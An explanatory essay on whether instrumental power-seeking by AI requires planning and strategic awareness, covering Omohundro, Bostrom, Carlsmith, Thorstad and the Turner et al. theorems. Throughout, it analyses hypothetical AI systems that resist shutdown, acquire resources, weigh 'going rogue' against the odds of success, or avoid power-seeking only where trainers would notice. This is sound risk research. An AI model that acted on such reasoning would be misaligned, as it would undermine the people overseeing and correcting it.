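# Does Instrumental Power-Seeking Require Planning and Strategic Awareness?

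## The question and the terms it uses

Instrumental power-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps power because power serves some further objective. Many arguments about AI risk start from the idea that capable AI systems would behave this way almost whatever their objectives were, since money, computing power and continued operation help with nearly anything. It is much less settled how well a system must be able to plan, and how much it must understand about what power would do for it, before this idea applies.

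The AI company OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither side was rewarded for touching the objects, yet the agents learned to seize them, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) cites these agents as an early case of AI systems "discovering" that resources are useful, but concedes that it "isn't clear" how much planning it makes sense to ascribe to them. The concession is awkward because his argument concerns systems that plan and that understand what power would bring them. The agents may have planned more than their simplicity suggests. Or something that looks much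 like power-seeking may be able to arise without planning, which would raise the question of why his argument includes planning at all.

### Where the idea comes from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so if the robot chooses whatever action leads to the most expected wins, it will act to prevent the unplugging, even though its designers never instructed it to survive. It also has reason to acquire computers and money, which would improve its chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) later sorted the drives into four groups: self-protection, acquiring resources,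 using them efficiently, and self-improvement.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He adds that he does not care whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The argument applies however the system is built, but at one step Omohundro says the system needs "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". The chess robot could hardly do without this ability, because it has to compare a future in which it stays plugged in with one in which it is unplugged. As Omohundro gives it, the argument does not cover a chess player that cannot represent the second future.

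The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea the name it now carries, instrumental convergence. His thesis has two halves. Certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations; and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. A final goal here is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues for the sake of something else. Bostrom discusses five convergent means, which have become the usual list:

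- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists later can usually do more for a goal that reaches into the future.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning the protection of its final goals from change. An agent with altered goals would stop working for the present ones.
- Cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning and more information tend to produce better decisions.
- Better technology, which turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
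- Resources, such as matter, energy and computing power.

Bostrom notes exceptions to all five. An agent might change its own goals so that partners can trust it to keep a bargain. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain, for which it has little further use. An agent that arrives after its competitors have taken everything may find that expansion isn't worth the cost. Convergence is a claim about what tends to help across many goals and situations, so a given means may not help at all in a particular case.

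Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal among people in modern societies, yet nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it. They do it because they recognise a reason to. This recognition matters to his thesis, which argues from the usefulness of certain means to their pursuit. That step depends on intelligence, which he understands roughly as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise its instrumental reasons. He therefore mostly discusses a hypothetical superintelligence, which reasons far better than any human and can more or less be assumed to recognise these reasons, whereas the hide-and-seek agents cannot.

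### Planning, strategic awareness and power

Carlsmith took the idea from Omohundro and Bostrom and tried to state it without treating AI systems as maximisers of a utility function, the numerical score of outcomes that Omohundro's version relies on. He instead describes the mental abilities involved. He defines a system as engaging in agentic planning if it forms and carries out plans "in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world". His central example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. This person has some representation of which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses it to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly by the person's own criteria.

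Under this definition, a system's objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant, the system need not store them as an explicit formula, and it need not plan all the time. Carlsmith does not require the system's internal machinery to work literally as described, only closely enough to justify the same predictions. He stresses planning because people readily say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a house warm, but are less tempted to say that it plans to. Producing a plan is not sufficient, however. A language model (a system trained to predict text) that writes a good business plan on request qualifies only if it produces the plan in order to select actions that promote its own objectives.

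An agentic planner may or may not also have strategic awareness. It does if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests that such a system could say about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also have to use that knowledge when it plans. Strategic awareness comes in degrees. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. By the same reasoning, the hide-and-seek agents lack it too, however well they may plan, because their training covered only blocks, ramps and opponents in a simulation. Strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense therefore does not explain why they locked the ramps.

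Situational awareness, as distinct from strategic awareness, is a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, for example that it is a trained model and that someone is testing it. A system could know this and still have only a poor idea of what control over a bank account or a data centre would let it do.

By power, Carlsmith means roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. He suggests that one can also think of it as having more options, since an agent with more options is more likely to find a good one. Because the definition is relative to an environment, even simple objects can count as power. Blocks and ramps are useless to anyone outside the game but useful to both teams inside it, although two opposed objectives in one small simulated world barely qualify as "many". As Carlsmith acknowledges, power is useful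 for achieving objectives almost by definition, so saying that it is useful tells us very little. The substantive questions are which things count as power in a given environment and whether a particular system will act on their usefulness.

That second matter is why Carlsmith brings in planning and awareness. He says he wants to pick out the kind of goal-oriented cognition a system must have for arguments about the value of power to be relevant to its behaviour. A system that foresees what a resource would do, and chooses its actions accordingly, can notice the resource's value and act on it. The value alone does not cause behaviour. Carlsmith thinks one could perhaps also make the case by asking how trained behaviour carries over to new conditions, but he finds it strongest when it relies on an expectation of planning. He also lists confusion about these concepts among his top candidates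 for how such arguments might mislead.

### Reward, policies and world models

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error. The system acts in an environment, and a program written by the designers computes a number, called the reward, based on what happens. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In modern systems, a neural network usually computes the policy. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that tended to precede high reward become more frequent, but this does not guarantee that the finished system represents the reward, let alone wants it.

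A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of actions. Designers of a model-based system give it a world model or a way to learn one, and have it use the model to choose actions. Model-free learners are designed without this component, and reward shapes their policies directly.

A toy case makes the difference plain. Suppose that a robot must pick up a key before it can open a door, that opening the door earns a reward of 1, and that the robot gets one chance at the key on each attempt. A common model-free method keeps a number for each action in each situation, which serves as an estimate of the reward to come. After every step the method moves the number for the action just taken towards a target: the reward received, plus the best number available at the next step, shrunk by a discount factor because that reward lies further off. With a discount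 factor of 0.9, the numbers settle as follows:

value of opening the door = 1

value of picking up the key = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

value of walking past the key = 0

The robot now takes the key every time. In a way it has learned that keys are useful, but its table of numbers doesn't record that keys open doors. A model-based robot would store that kind of fact and use it, when choosing what to do, to work out that taking the key would let it open the door and reach the reward.

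As long as nothing changes, the two robots behave alike. Suppose both are then told that the door no longer leads to a reward. The model-based robot can stop fetching the key on its next attempt. The model-free robot, if it has only its table, cannot use this information, so it will keep fetching the key until enough unrewarded trips have lowered the values in the table. Its key-fetching is a learned habit, meaning behaviour that persists because it led to reward in the past, not because the robot currently foresees the result and acts to bring it about.

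This contrast is less clear for large neural networks. "Model-free" describes how designers built and trained a system, but a large enough network under enough training pressure may learn to predict the results of its actions even though nobody built it to. So we can't determine whether the hide-and-seek agents, or any other trained networks, make such predictions from the name of the training method alone.

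### Three meanings of "need"

The question of whether power-seeking needs planning and awareness contains several questions, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering different ones. Bostrom already separates these issues when he notes that instrumental reasons may exist, and an agent may even recognise them, without its behaviour being easy to predict.

Take the incentive first. An instrumental incentive is a fact about a situation: having some thing would help to achieve the objective in question. An ordinary chess program on a laptop would win more games with a hundred times the processing power. That is true although the program can do nothing except choose moves, and has no notion of a processor. For the incentive to exist there must be an objective, or something that plays the part of one, and an environment in which power would serve it. Planning and awareness do not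 come into it. (When one may credit a system with an objective is a hard question in its own right.)

A system can have an incentive to gain power without responding to it. The chess program has such an incentive, but the usefulness of processors has no effect on its choice of moves. Foresight can produce a response, as it does in Omohundro's chess robot, and so can training. The model-free robot came to fetch keys because fetching them had been rewarded. Carlsmith writes that the hide-and-seek agents "learned behavior responsive to this fact", meaning the fact that control of the objects affected their reward, but he leaves open how much they planned. Behaviour can therefore respond to the value of a resource without strategic awareness and perhaps without planning. Whether such behaviour counts as instrumental power-seeking is still open to dispute, since instrumental power-seeking by definition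 occurs because power serves an objective, and in a system acting from habit that connection comes from its training history rather than from anything it foresees.

Planning and awareness seem hardest to do without when we want to predict what a system will do. Suppose both robots are in a new building, where the door is jammed and a crowbar lies on the floor. If the planner's model covers crowbars, we can predict that it will pick this one up, even though no robot of its kind has ever done so. We can predict very little about the habitual robot, except that it may reach for things that resemble keys. Arguments about AI risk depend on predictions of the first sort, because they concern opportunities that training never offered, such as a real chance to escape human control. Carlsmith argues that we should by default expect a system to seek power in a given circumstance if it would be planning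 towards some problematic objective there, if power would promote that objective, and if the system's models put it in a position to recognise this. The version without planning needs a different premise, that the system's trained behaviour will generalise to the circumstance, and Carlsmith grants that the argument then depends heavily on this premise.

He also says that he tried to build the validity of such predictions into his definitions, so that a system counts as an agentic planner only if it is close enough to one for the predictions to hold. This makes it less surprising that strategically aware planners are predictable seekers of power. It also means that much of the argument depends on showing which actual systems, if any, meet the definitions.

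## The argument that planning and awareness lead to power-seeking

Carlsmith predicts that a system will seek power in a given circumstance on the basis of three premises: the system would be planning towards a problematic objective, power would promote that objective, and the system's models of the world would put it in a position to recognise this. He presents the link between these premises and power-seeking as empirical, so a system could conceivably meet all three and still not seek power.

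### What each premise contributes

The planning premise connects the value of power to what the system does. Without it, the usefulness of power can affect behaviour only through training. The system also has to be planning in C itself. Carlsmith points out that people often act without planning, as when someone pulls a hand away from a hot stove. Similarly, an AI system might plan its deliveries in detail but follow a fixed routine when it receives a shutdown command. We could not then infer from its skill with deliveries whether it would resist the command.

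The word "problematic" refers to faults in the system's objectives. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and comes from such a fault, rather than from a fault in the system's abilities. If a trading system tries to make money for its owner but buys a stock that then falls, its behaviour is mistaken but not misaligned. A planner with good objectives would also find power useful, but its objectives could include limits on how to get it. Faulty objectives matter because they make a system likely to seek power in ways its designers did not want.

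The usefulness premise, that there is an instrumental incentive in C, can be false even for a capable and well-informed planner. Many kinds of power become useful only after a while, so a planner whose goals concern only the near future has less reason to pursue them. A system that already controls everything its objective depends on, and expects nobody to interfere, has little to gain from more power.

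The recognition premise excludes planners such as AlphaGo. More processors would help AlphaGo win, but it models only the game, so none of the plans it examines involves getting more processors.

Carlsmith needs predictions of this form for a broader hypothesis. He holds that if a highly capable, strategically aware planner has problematic objectives, and some of its planned behaviour is misaligned as a result, then in general we should expect that it would also seek power in unintended ways on some inputs. These inputs can be anything compatible with basic physical conditions in our universe. This makes the hypothesis weaker than it sounds, since a system could fit it and never receive an input that would lead it to seek power.

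Carlsmith also warns that the prediction may not hold for "sufficiently weak/loose versions" of planning and awareness, and that people can slide between weak and strong versions within one argument. This could easily happen with the hide-and-seek agents. Someone might say that the agents plan, meaning only that they lock the ramps early and benefit later. The same person might then reason that planners notice new opportunities, and conclude that these agents would seize an unfamiliar tool if one appeared. That conclusion depends on the agents predicting what the tool would do, and the evidence showed only that their behaviour was well timed. The prediction is fairly safe for any system that meets Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning, but a system can plan in the loose sense without meeting that definition.

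### A planner that never considers power

Carlsmith tests the prediction on an imaginary AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to send electricity only to town A during certain storms. Town B may suffer badly, but the system isn't seeking power. It doesn't hack into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, and it doesn't resist when people try to remove its influence over the grid.

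Now suppose this system is strategically aware and plans strategically. It could represent what extra computers or continued control would do for town A, but it never considers a plan that involves seeking power. If such a plan would help town A, all three premises seem to hold and the prediction still fails. The gap is in the phrase "in a position to recognise". A planner can only compare plans it has come up with, and this one never comes up with plans that involve seeking power. Carlsmith can see how training might produce such a system. Trainers would presumably penalise any power-seeking they observed, which might teach the system not to consider such plans, even if other faults survived.

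He replies that the system's planning would have to be "pruned" in a very specific way. The system uses a broad and accurate model of the world to look for ways of supplying town A, but it must consistently ignore the fact that power would help whenever it would. He allows that this may prove easy to train, but naively it feels to him like "a delicate dance".

Humans offer an apparent precedent, which the researcher Ben Garfinkel suggested to Carlsmith. People rarely consider plans that involve murdering someone, perhaps because their upbringing reinforced the rule against it. Carlsmith answers that people give up nothing by ignoring such plans, because murder hardly ever serves their objectives anyway. They object to it in itself, and they would lose so much else by committing it. If murder did regularly serve someone's objectives, as it might for a sociopath in a violent and lawless place,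 he would expect that person to consider it much more often.

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguished between failing to consider a plan you would reject and failing to consider one that would serve your goals. You may never have considered embezzling money from your company, but you would reject the idea immediately if you did. A sociopath who feels no guilt may never have considered robbing an elderly neighbour, although he would profit greatly from it. Only the sociopath is making a mistake by his own standards. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on mistakes of this sort, because safety would then depend on a superintelligent system continuing to make them.

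The grid system resembles the sociopath. In another version of the case, the system's criteria for choosing plans give very low scores to plans that involve unintended power-seeking, so it resembles you in the embezzlement example. Seeking power wouldn't promote that system's objectives on the whole, so the usefulness premise is false and the prediction doesn't apply. Carlsmith admits that the two versions are hard to tell apart in practice. The murder analogy gives some reason to doubt that pruning would last when the ignored plans are good ones. It doesn't show how thoroughly training could shape an artificial system's search, which is an empirical question.

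### Why most people do not seek much power

People plan and understand what money and influence would do for them, but most don't devote their lives to getting either. If the strategically aware planners we know best are often content with a modest share, planning seems only loosely connected to power-seeking.

Carlsmith accepts part of this objection. Whether someone seeks power depends on how their abilities, objectives and circumstances fit together. Most people are about as capable as those around them, laws and social pressure constrain them, and many ways of gaining power would violate ethical rules they care about. Trying to found a billion-dollar company isn't worth the effort for most people, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He concludes that human behaviour is compatible with instrumental convergence once we look at cases where power is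 easy to get.

The cheque example shows that people who seem to lack ambition still respond to the value of money. But it is a very favourable example, because crossing the street takes almost no effort and, as he describes the case, harms nobody. The power-seeking that worries him would harm other people, and a person who would pick up the cheque might refuse to take the same sum from a neighbour. The example therefore supports the prediction where gaining power has almost no downside, moral or otherwise.

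Carlsmith also discusses an objection, which he attributes to the psychologist Steven Pinker among others, that humans want power because evolution selected for that desire, and AI systems will not share that history. He notes that some versions of this miss the argument, which is based on the usefulness of power to any planner with suitable objectives, not on the fact that humans seek it. A better version is that nobody was trying to keep humans from wanting power as they evolved, whereas AI developers can try to build systems that don't want it. As with the grid system, this depends on how well training can remove one type of plan while leaving the rest of the planning intact.

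### Dropping the planning premise

In a footnote, Carlsmith thanks the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and sketches a version of the argument that mentions neither plans nor objectives. Suppose a system reliably brings about some type of outcome, X, in many different and complicated situations. Suppose also that this behaviour is likely to carry over to another situation, C, and that seeking power there would promote X. Then we should expect the system to seek power in C.

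This version is attractive because we can apply it without looking inside the system or settling what counts as a plan. The robot that fetches keys out of habit was trained in a single building, which gave us no reason to think it would use a crowbar on a jammed door. If it had instead been trained in ten thousand buildings, with every sort of lock, obstacle and tool, and had reached the reward in nearly all of them, we would have some reason to expect it to succeed in the next building too, even if it had to use a crowbar. This would hold whatever was going on inside the robot.

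However, the argument needs a strong assumption about generalisation. Carlsmith says that the argument depends heavily on it, though he expects it to be plausible for a system that training has optimised across enough different circumstances. But a real opportunity to escape human control may be unlike anything in training. He also thinks that the case is weaker if the trainers selected for systems that promote X without any power-seeking the trainers could observe. We then cannot tell from the training record alone which rule the system has learned. For example, it may have learned to promote X by any means except seeking power, or to avoid seeking power only where the trainers would notice, and these rules lead to different behaviour in C.

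Planning may re-enter the argument here, because a general ability to promote X may tend to require something like planning and strategic awareness. If it does, asking how the behaviour generalises is much the same as asking how far training can prune a planner's search. Carlsmith is cautious about claims that a task requires such abilities. His impression is that people have a poor record of inferring that an AI system will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. For example, it is unclear whether AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, does any high-level planning, though one might have thought the game demanded it. The version of the argument without planning thus applies to more systems, but it supports confident predictions only for those with very broad training.

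Training could also lead a system to value power for its own sake, because power accompanied success during training. Carlsmith regards this as a real possibility but sets it aside because it requires a different argument, which would have to show that training instils this particular motive, not only that power is useful for many objectives.

### The 2025 revision

By 2025, Carlsmith thought that some of his earlier work had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. In a new essay, he asks what conditions must hold before an AI system "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks or keeps power in problematic and unintended ways. He groups these conditions by whether they concern the system's agency, motivation or incentives. They describe the central case, in which the system seeks power as part of a plan to achieve something else.

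There are four agency prerequisites:

- Planning capability. The system can search over plans for achieving outcomes, choose between them by some criteria, and carry them out.
- Behaviour driven by planning. Planning has to produce what the system does in the case at hand, which a language model's ability to write a business plan does not guarantee.
- Coherent execution. The system has to follow through later on the plan it chooses now. People often fail at this, as when they resolve to go to the gym every day and don't.
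- Consideration of rogue options. The system's search has to include a plan for gaining power. This takes a good enough model of the world, which is where strategic awareness comes in, and a search that actually reaches such plans.

The grid system is no longer a counterexample under this list, because it fails the last condition. But anyone who predicts power-seeking now has to argue that the system would consider seeking power, whereas the earlier version required only that the system be in a position to see the value of doing so. The list also makes coherence a separate condition, which matters for language-model agents whose goals drift during long tasks.

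Carlsmith judged in 2025 that existing AI agents already had the planning capability, the planning-driven behaviour and the coherence, "at least in weak forms". He found it harder to say whether their searches included rogue options. The qualification "weak" is important given his own warning about weak and strong concepts, because the argument may not predict the behaviour of a system that plans only weakly.

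The motivation prerequisites are that the system cares to some degree about causing outcomes in the world, and that it does so over a long enough period. It need not value the outcomes for their own sake, so long as it cares enough about some outcome for power to help. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into more computers, but it may not have time. A system asked to help a company grow over five years has more time. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about the unlimited future, though he thinks training could produce them by accident.

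### Working through the incentives

An AI system can meet all of these conditions and still do best, by its own standards, by not seeking power, which is what the incentive prerequisites are meant to capture. Carlsmith compares the appeal of the system's best rogue option with how satisfied it would be with its best non-rogue option. The appeal of going rogue depends on how likely it is to succeed, how much the system wants the power it would end up with (its "ambition"), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power (its "inhibition"), and how much it dislikes trying and failing.

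His example is an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she would get about $10 million, but she would have to abandon her normal life and live under a false identity in another country. She would also have to lie and steal. If she fails, she may simply not get in, or the police may catch her.

Carlsmith gives no figures for how much she cares about each of these things, so the following values are invented. Let keeping her job be worth 20 to her, and $10 million in hiding be worth 100. Lying and stealing cost her 30. The failures, averaged over the mild and the serious ones, cost her 60. Then:

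value of trying = chance of success × (pay-out − cost of the path) − chance of failure × cost of failure

value of trying = 0.5 × (100 − 30) − 0.5 × 60 = 5

Since 5 is less than 20, she keeps working. If her chance of success rises to 90 per cent, the value of trying becomes 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 60 = 57, and she steals. The two options are equally good when her chance is about 62 per cent. But suppose she finds lying and stealing much more repugnant, and gives them a value of −85. Even certain success would then be worth only 15 to her, so she stays honest whatever her chance of success. Even with her original scruples, she would turn down the 90 per cent chance if a better job raised the value of her present life to 60.

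In all of these variations she plans, understands what the money would do for her, and would be helped by having it, but she steals in only one. The example also doesn't depend on exact calculation, since Carlsmith assumes only that AI systems give more weight to likelier outcomes, not that they strictly calculate expected values.

The same sum shows why older arguments needed so little detail. They were often about a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Such a system has almost no chance of failing, and it can probably find a route that its inhibitions do not rule out. Both factors then drop out of the sum, and the system only has to prefer the world after a takeover, even slightly, to its best alternative. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's example of a system that is given the task of making a single paperclip and takes over the world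 to be extra sure that it has succeeded. The plan looks much less sensible if there is even a modest risk that failure would destroy the paperclip. Carlsmith concludes that when takeover is hard, or possible only by a few routes, we have to examine the system's particular options and motives, and he describes his own 2021 report as "somewhat guilty" of neglecting this.

The usefulness premise is a second place in the 2021 prediction where a strong claim can slip into a weak one. The claim that power "would promote its objectives" could mean that power would help with one of the things the system cares about, which is easy to show but doesn't tell us what the system will do. It could instead mean that seeking power is the best option overall, given everything the system cares about. That reading makes the prediction much more secure, but showing that the premise is true then requires knowing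 a good deal about the system.

### From useful to pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this gap the centre of his case against the argument. He starts from Bostrom's thesis, which moves from the usefulness of certain means to their pursuit, and separates three claims:

- Goal Realization. Some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
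- Goal Pursuit. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization concerns one goal at a time, but agents have several and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even larger. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks the argument for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he argues that neither the informal case for it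 nor the mathematical theorems establish it.

The informal argument is that developers will deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. The argument needs far worse misalignment. This could be what he calls catastrophic underweighting, where the system regards human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. It could also be rapid swamping, where the system values some other goal so highly that achievable gains outweigh even a large loss. For instance, if a system counted disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 and each extra tonne of paperclips as a gain of 1, it would take only 1,001 extra tonnes to outweigh disempowerment.

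Thorstad doubts that flaws in training will produce errors on this scale. The known examples often involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they were meant to open. He expects such mistakes to become fewer and narrower as systems grow more capable and train on more varied material. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer that quickly gives tumours to every living person so that it can run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would consider this if it had the same goal, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

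Thorstad's exchange is weak evidence about what a capable agent would do. Carlsmith had already said that he expected advanced systems to understand what people want, and that the difficult part is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. Asking a model a hypothetical question mainly tests its understanding. A better test would be to give a model a goal, tools and a real opportunity to act, and observe what it does. The exchange does count against an old worry that a system would cause a disaster by taking a badly worded instruction literally.

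A defender can also argue that if takeover is easy, even a slight preference for power is enough to motivate it. This defence works only for systems that would be glad to have the power once they held it, and showing that a system plans well does not show that it would be. Ease removes the fear of failure, and having many routes to power may remove the objections to any particular one, but neither matters if the agent dislikes the result. Thorstad's bank robbery example already assumes that he would get away with it, and he says that most people find the prospect of world domination unappealing. Similarly, if the employee values life with the money less than her job, no improvement in the odds will tempt her.

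It may be more promising to question whether the risk argument needs a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Carlsmith's own premises are that some deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, and that this will add up to the disempowerment of humanity. "Some" requires fewer systems than "a wide range", and their combined effect could be catastrophic even if no single system aimed at world domination. A defender of the argument would then have to explain why people would fail to stop many smaller grabs for power before they added up, which depends on institutions as much as on AI systems.

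Goal Pursuit would be enough to establish the weaker claim that planning and awareness lead to some power-seeking. Thorstad grants that people seek power in this everyday sense, and gives his own hope of receiving his salary every month as an example. He also notes, without pursuing the point, that many arguments for Goal Pursuit assume that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimising for them, which may not be obvious.

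## What the formal results assume about the agent

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that power helps with most goals, and since 2019 several researchers have tried to prove versions of this claim. Their theorems concern rewards, options and choices, and don't explicitly include awareness. An agent may still need it, because each theorem assumes something about how the agent chooses, and an agent that knew nothing of its options could rarely choose that way.

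### Optimal agents and what they know

Most of these theorems use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. The model has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent's score is the sum of the rewards it receives, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. A policy is optimal if no other policy achieves a higher expected score from any state.

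The definition of an optimal policy does not specify how the agent chooses its actions. Such a policy could come from a planner that searches a world model, or from a table of numbers that a model-free learner filled in over many attempts. It only has to pick a best action in every state, including states the agent has never visited. In the basic model, the policy also receives the true state as input, so the agent is never unsure which state it is in.

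Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions would usually be optimal if we did not know the reward function. A small case shows the idea. Suppose that a robot can switch itself off, which leads to one end state, or stay on and then choose among three others: it can settle in a workshop, in a garden or on a roof. Draw the values of the four end states independently from one continuous distribution, and suppose that the robot cares only about where it ends up. Each end state is equally likely to be the best of the four. An optimal robot stays on unless the off state is the best, so:

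probability of staying on = 3/4

The robot doesn't value survival in itself. Staying on simply leads to three of the four places that might turn out to be best.

Now suppose that the robot's world model contains the off state and the workshop, but not the garden or the roof. Both exist, and the robot could reach them, but it cannot consider them. It compares two values, and either is equally likely to be higher:

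probability of staying on = 1/2

The environment and the values are the same as before, but the robot now switches itself off in a quarter of all cases even though the garden or the roof would have been better. In those cases it has an incentive to stay on but doesn't respond to it. The tendency to stay on came from knowing where staying on would lead. This knowledge isn't a separate assumption of the theorem because an optimal agent, by definition, acts as if it had it.

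The knowledge need not be detailed. Suppose that the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the robot knows the value of the off state. It also knows that staying on would give it a choice of three end states, but it can't learn their values until it has stayed on. The best of three such values is 3/4 on average, so the robot stays on whenever the off state is worth less than 3/4, which also has a probability of 3/4. The robot can't foresee where it will end up, but understanding that staying on gives it options is enough to make it usually stay on.

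In an appendix, Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that can go left, where two end states are easy to reach, or right, where there are three. Two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. By the paper's main definition, the agent has more power on the right. But an agent that learns the environment by acting at random will almost certainly never find those two actions, so in a sense it has more power on the left. They compare this to a lottery, where some policy has you pick the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They therefore offer a second definition, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about, so that an agent's power increases as it learns about its environment. The main theorems use the first definition.

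### What "most" and "power" mean

When Turner and colleagues write that something is optimal for "most" reward functions, they are counting the ways to rearrange rewards among states. Suppose there are four end states, one of which is being switched off, and they are worth 10, 5, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the states. The off state gets the 10 in 6 of them and another state gets it in the other 18, so staying on is optimal three times as often as switching off.

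The general proof relies on a symmetry in the environment. Suppose we can relabel the states so that everything the agent could do after one action matches something it could do after another. Then every reward function that favours the action that leaves fewer options has a partner, with the values swapped, that favours the action that leaves more. So for any starting set of values, at least as many rearrangements of those values among the states favour keeping options open as favour closing them. But this count weights all rearrangements equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice than others.

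They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (optimal score from the state − reward at the state)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the average is taken over a range of reward functions. Subtracting the current state's reward leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front converts their sum to roughly an average reward per step. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent must accept that state's value, which is 1/2 on average. The state in which the robot chooses among three end states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three values.

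This definition of power does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the second is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3. A state can have a high average value because it is extremely useful for a few goals, even if it is a detour for most.

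The discount factor, γ, matters because many kinds of power bring rewards only after a delay. Suppose the robot reaches the off state in one step but needs two steps to reach any of the others, and receives no reward in between. It should now stay on only if γ times the highest of the three values exceeds the value of the off state. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of this is 3γ/4. A patient robot, with γ close to 1, still stays on about three times in four, but one with a γ of 0.5 does so only three times in eight.

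Some of the theorems hold for every discount factor, but they require a symmetry so exact that an extra step of delay can break it. The result about shutdown covers many more environments, but it assumes an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on how long it takes to get there. If the agent can never leave the shutdown state and could settle in several other states instead, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for instance, avoiding the ghosts is usually optimal even under reward functions that look nothing like the game's usual score.

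### Agents that do not optimise

Real systems are rarely optimal, so it matters whether the argument holds without this assumption. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure takes some setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a fixed swap of values turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. If several such swaps produce different settings, the tendency to choose from the second set is stronger. With three swaps, as in the robot example, at least three times as many rearrangements of the values favour staying on as favour switching off.

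Many procedures have this property, including satisficing, which means accepting any outcome that is good enough. Turner and Tadepalli take a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes (dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple) and assign them the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Their satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. In two of the six possible arrangements, dying is worth 0 and both fruits are good enough, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, dying and one fruit are good enough, so it survives half the time. An agent that always seeks the worst outcome also tends to survive, and so does one that picks an outcome at random.

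The random agent and the satisficer don't have to choose the best outcome, but they must still be able to find their way to the one they pick. The random agent picks an outcome at random and then brings it about, so it has to be able to reach all of them. Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a random destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random. If our robot picks one of the four end states at random and goes there, it stays on with probability 3/4. If it tosses a coin between the off button and the on button, the probability is 1/2. The satisficer has to know which outcomes are good enough and how to reach them.

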